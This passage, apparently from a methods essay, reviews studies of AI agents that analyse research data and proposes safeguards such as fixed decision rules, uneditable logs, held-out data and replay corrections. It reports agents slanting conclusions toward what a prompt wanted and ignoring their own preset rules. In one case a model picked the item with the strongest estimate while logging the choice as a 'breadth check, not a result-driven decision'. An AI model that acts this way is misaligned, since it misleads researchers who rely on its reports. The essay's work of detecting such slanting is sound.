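A model can also distort a verdict without running any statistics. For *Reporting Under Pressure*, published in September 2026, Balani and Panda gave a model finished summaries of results and asked what they showed. They combined four summaries with four requests and collected 30 responses for each combination, 480 in total. A second language model, acting as judge, compared each response with the correct interpretation. The table shows how often the judge found that the response got the facts wrong:

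| Summary | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Request for harsh criticism | Request to look for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Apparent effect explained by response length | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, 120 observations | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| No effect detected, 24 observations | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

When asked for harsh criticism, the model treated a real and consistent effect as suspect, for instance by citing the sample size or arguing that the effect was too similar across tasks. The request told the model to look only for weaknesses, so part of the result comes from following that instruction. Still, researchers who ask for brutal criticism to counteract flattery may discard a real finding, and the plain request for honesty was much safer.

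Most of the responses behind the 100% in the last column wrongly called the result a credible null. They rightly declined to claim a positive effect and pointed out that the sample was small, but 24 observations can't distinguish the absence of an effect from an effect that the study was too small to detect. The user had asked for signs of an effect, so this error went against what the user wanted and was not flattery.

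One weakness of the experiment is that the judge gave nearly all responses contradictory labels under harsh criticism of the real effect. It labeled separately whether a response was factually wrong and whether it was correct but slanted in tone, though by definition a response can't be both. It marked 97% of these responses as factually wrong and 100% as correct but slanted. The 97% figure therefore needs confirmation from human readers. Balani and Panda don't name the judge or the model that wrote the responses.

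The experiment also used only one summary of each type. Thirty responses to one table show how consistently the model reacts to that table, but not how it would react to others. The model could not reanalyse the data, so the experiment tested only the last of the three points at which an analysis can bend. With the raw data, the model might have run checks that settled the question, or searched for results that suited the request.

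### Running every reasonable specification

Agents also make it cheap to check whether a result is robust. An analysis in the study by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which concerns experiments that use AI agents as subjects, warns that low costs and many defensible choices invite selective searching. But the same low costs make it practical to publish a multiverse analysis with hundreds of specifications.

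This is an improvement over a paper with one specification and a few robustness checks. If 300 specifications give estimates between 4 and 6 points, it hardly matters which one the agent chose. Agents also run some checks more routinely than people do. In the immigration study, both agents planned in every run to compare different sources of immigration data, and none of the human teams' plans mentioned this.

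Conclusions are harder to draw when the specifications disagree. Jessica (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, asked Claude Code to rerun the analysis from one of Jessica's own papers with many variations. Claude Code summarised the results by reporting how often they were significant. Jessica objects that this frequency has no clear meaning because the specifications are not a random sample from anything. It depends on which specifications the agent happened to include.

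Running many specifications also doesn't stop an agent from slanting its conclusion. Claude Code tried dozens per run even with the neutral prompt, but it still reported support for the hypothesis when told to look for it.

Miao and colleagues propose a more formal way to use many specifications. Their m-value is the probability that another reasonable analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. To estimate it, they have many agents analyse the data under varied prompts, log every specification that passes a methods check, and find where the reported result falls among them. In the immigration study with human teams, 13.5% of the reported analyses were among the most extreme 5%, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the teams had picked at random from the possible analyses.

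The m-value measures how unusual a result is, so it can look reassuring even when an agent selected an ordinary result because of its p-value. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value of 0.23 for one of GPT-6-Luna's immigration analyses, which means the estimate was unremarkable among 811 alternatives. But their own test showed that the agent picked this analysis more often when its result was significant.

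### Fixing the decision rule in advance

The choice of decision rule greatly affects the risk of a false positive. Suppose immigration has no effect, and each test has a 2.5% chance of giving a significant negative estimate. If the tests are independent, the chance that the study declares the hypothesis supported is:

| Rule for declaring support | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| One chosen test is significant and negative | 2.5% |
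| Either of two tests is | 4.9% |
| Any of 12 tests is (six survey items, stock and flow) | 26% |
| At least four of six tests are | less than 0.001% |

Answers to related survey items are correlated, so the differences would be smaller in practice. A strict rule also misses more real effects. If each of six independent tests has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, the chance that at least four detect it is only 34%. Researchers can reasonably prefer different rules, but they need to choose one before they see the estimates.

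Alizadeh and colleagues' results suggest that the researcher should not leave the agent to set and apply the rule for judging the estimates. The agent wrote its plan after reading the instruction to seek support, and then often ignored its own rule. It is safer for the researcher to write the rule first and have a short program apply it to the table of estimates. The program can label the result "supported", "contradicted" or "inconclusive", and the agent can then explain that verdict. A person still has to check the explanation, because Balani and Panda's results suggest that a model's tone can shift even when its factual claims are correct.

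A decision rule protects the verdict from bias, but not the estimate behind it. Miao and colleagues fixed the quantity to be estimated, and agents with opposing beliefs still reached different estimates. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, also fixed this quantity and collected 4,946 analyses of three datasets from older Claude and Qwen models. Their prompts ranged from scepticism about the hypothesis to open encouragement of p-hacking. Among the analyses that passed an audit, the share supporting the hypothesis still differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two extremes.

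The plan therefore also has to fix the sample, the variables, the controls and the method. This removes most of the agent's freedom, which is the purpose of fixing a plan when testing a hypothesis. A researcher can still let the agent explore and report the result as exploratory.

### Logging the search

A finished report rarely shows how many other analyses the agent tried. In the study by Miao and colleagues, 86% of the agents' reported analyses passed an AI review for major errors. People with doctoral-level statistical training reviewed 40 of them, and 78% of those 40 received approval from a majority of reviewers. The reviewers approved analyses from both sides of each question because each analysis was defensible by itself.

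A complete log of the specifications an agent tried lets a reader see, for example, that the reported effect was the only significant one out of 40. The log should list every specification in order, with its sample, its estimate and the reason for trying it. The simplest way to get one is to make the agent fit all its models through a single function that saves each result to a file the agent can't edit.

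Auditing the logs catches some slanted analyses. Bertran and colleagues had a language model audit the complete record of each run. It rejected 53% to 57% of the runs whose prompts encouraged confirmation, compared with 21% to 23% of the others. But among the runs that passed, support for the hypothesis still differed widely between prompts, which shows that the audit missed many slanted analyses.

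The agent's comments in the log are less reliable than its record of what it ran. Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding for a pro-immigration think tank. The model ran the same regression on six survey items and chose the one about unemployment because "it has the clearest negative estimate". Yet in the same log, it had described looking at the other items as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". All six estimates were negative, so the model favoured a strong result over one the think tank would probably have liked.

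Readers also can't tell from the log of one session whether the researcher ran others. At $1.68 per analysis, 20 attempts cost about $34, and the researcher could keep only the one with the most convenient result. A useful log therefore covers every session on the project, including abandoned ones, and every change to the prompt. Nobody outside the project can fully verify that the log is complete unless the agent runs on a system the researcher doesn't control.

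### Held-out data and replays

Held-out data give stronger protection because the researcher doesn't need to know how the agent searched. The researcher splits the data at random before the agent starts and stores one part where the agent can't read it. The agent explores the rest and submits a finished program, which the researcher runs once on the held-out part. A result that was significant only by chance will usually fail this test.

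Holding out data leaves a smaller sample for the test. In one of Gunsilius and colleagues' simulations, the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points. A test fixed in advance detected this effect 79% of the time with all 2,000 participants, but would detect it only about half the time with 1,000. The immigration data are harder to split because people in the same country share the same immigration figures, so the researcher would have to hold out whole countries. The data contain more than 150,000 respondents but only 46 countries, which leaves few countries for either part.

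Gunsilius and colleagues propose an alternative that uses all the data for the main analysis. It exploits the fact that, unlike a person, an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt. The researcher first runs the agent's finished program on many random subsamples and separates those with a p-value at least as small as the original from the rest. New copies of the agent then analyse subsamples of both kinds, and the researcher records how often they choose the same analysis. The correction is

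corrected p-value = p × λ

where λ is the share of copies that choose the analysis when its p-value is at least that small, divided by the share that would choose it overall if there were no effect.

In the think-tank example, the original p-value was 0.0123. The copies chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 subsamples with small p-values (15.8%) and on 32 of 500 others (6.4%). If there were no effect, p-values this small would occur 1.23% of the time, so the copies would choose that analysis 6.5% of the time overall (0.0123 × 15.8% + 0.9877 × 6.4%). This makes λ about 2.4 and the corrected p-value about 0.03. The result remains significant, but the evidence is weaker than the agent reported.

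In the simulated trials without effects, this method reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5%, using 640 replays per trial. But with fewer replays, it detected the 6.2-point effect only 49.5% of the time, no better than holding out half of the data. The method also assumes that the agent accurately describes the analysis it chose, and that the researcher did not change the prompt after seeing results.

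Neither method works as intended if the agent already has the answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the original minimum-wage study in 18.7% of its logs, although the prompt had not identified it. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that researchers should run new experiments designed to challenge agents' findings. Social scientists often can't run an experiment on a question like immigration, but they can finalize the program and the decision rule before the next wave of the survey and then apply both to the new data.
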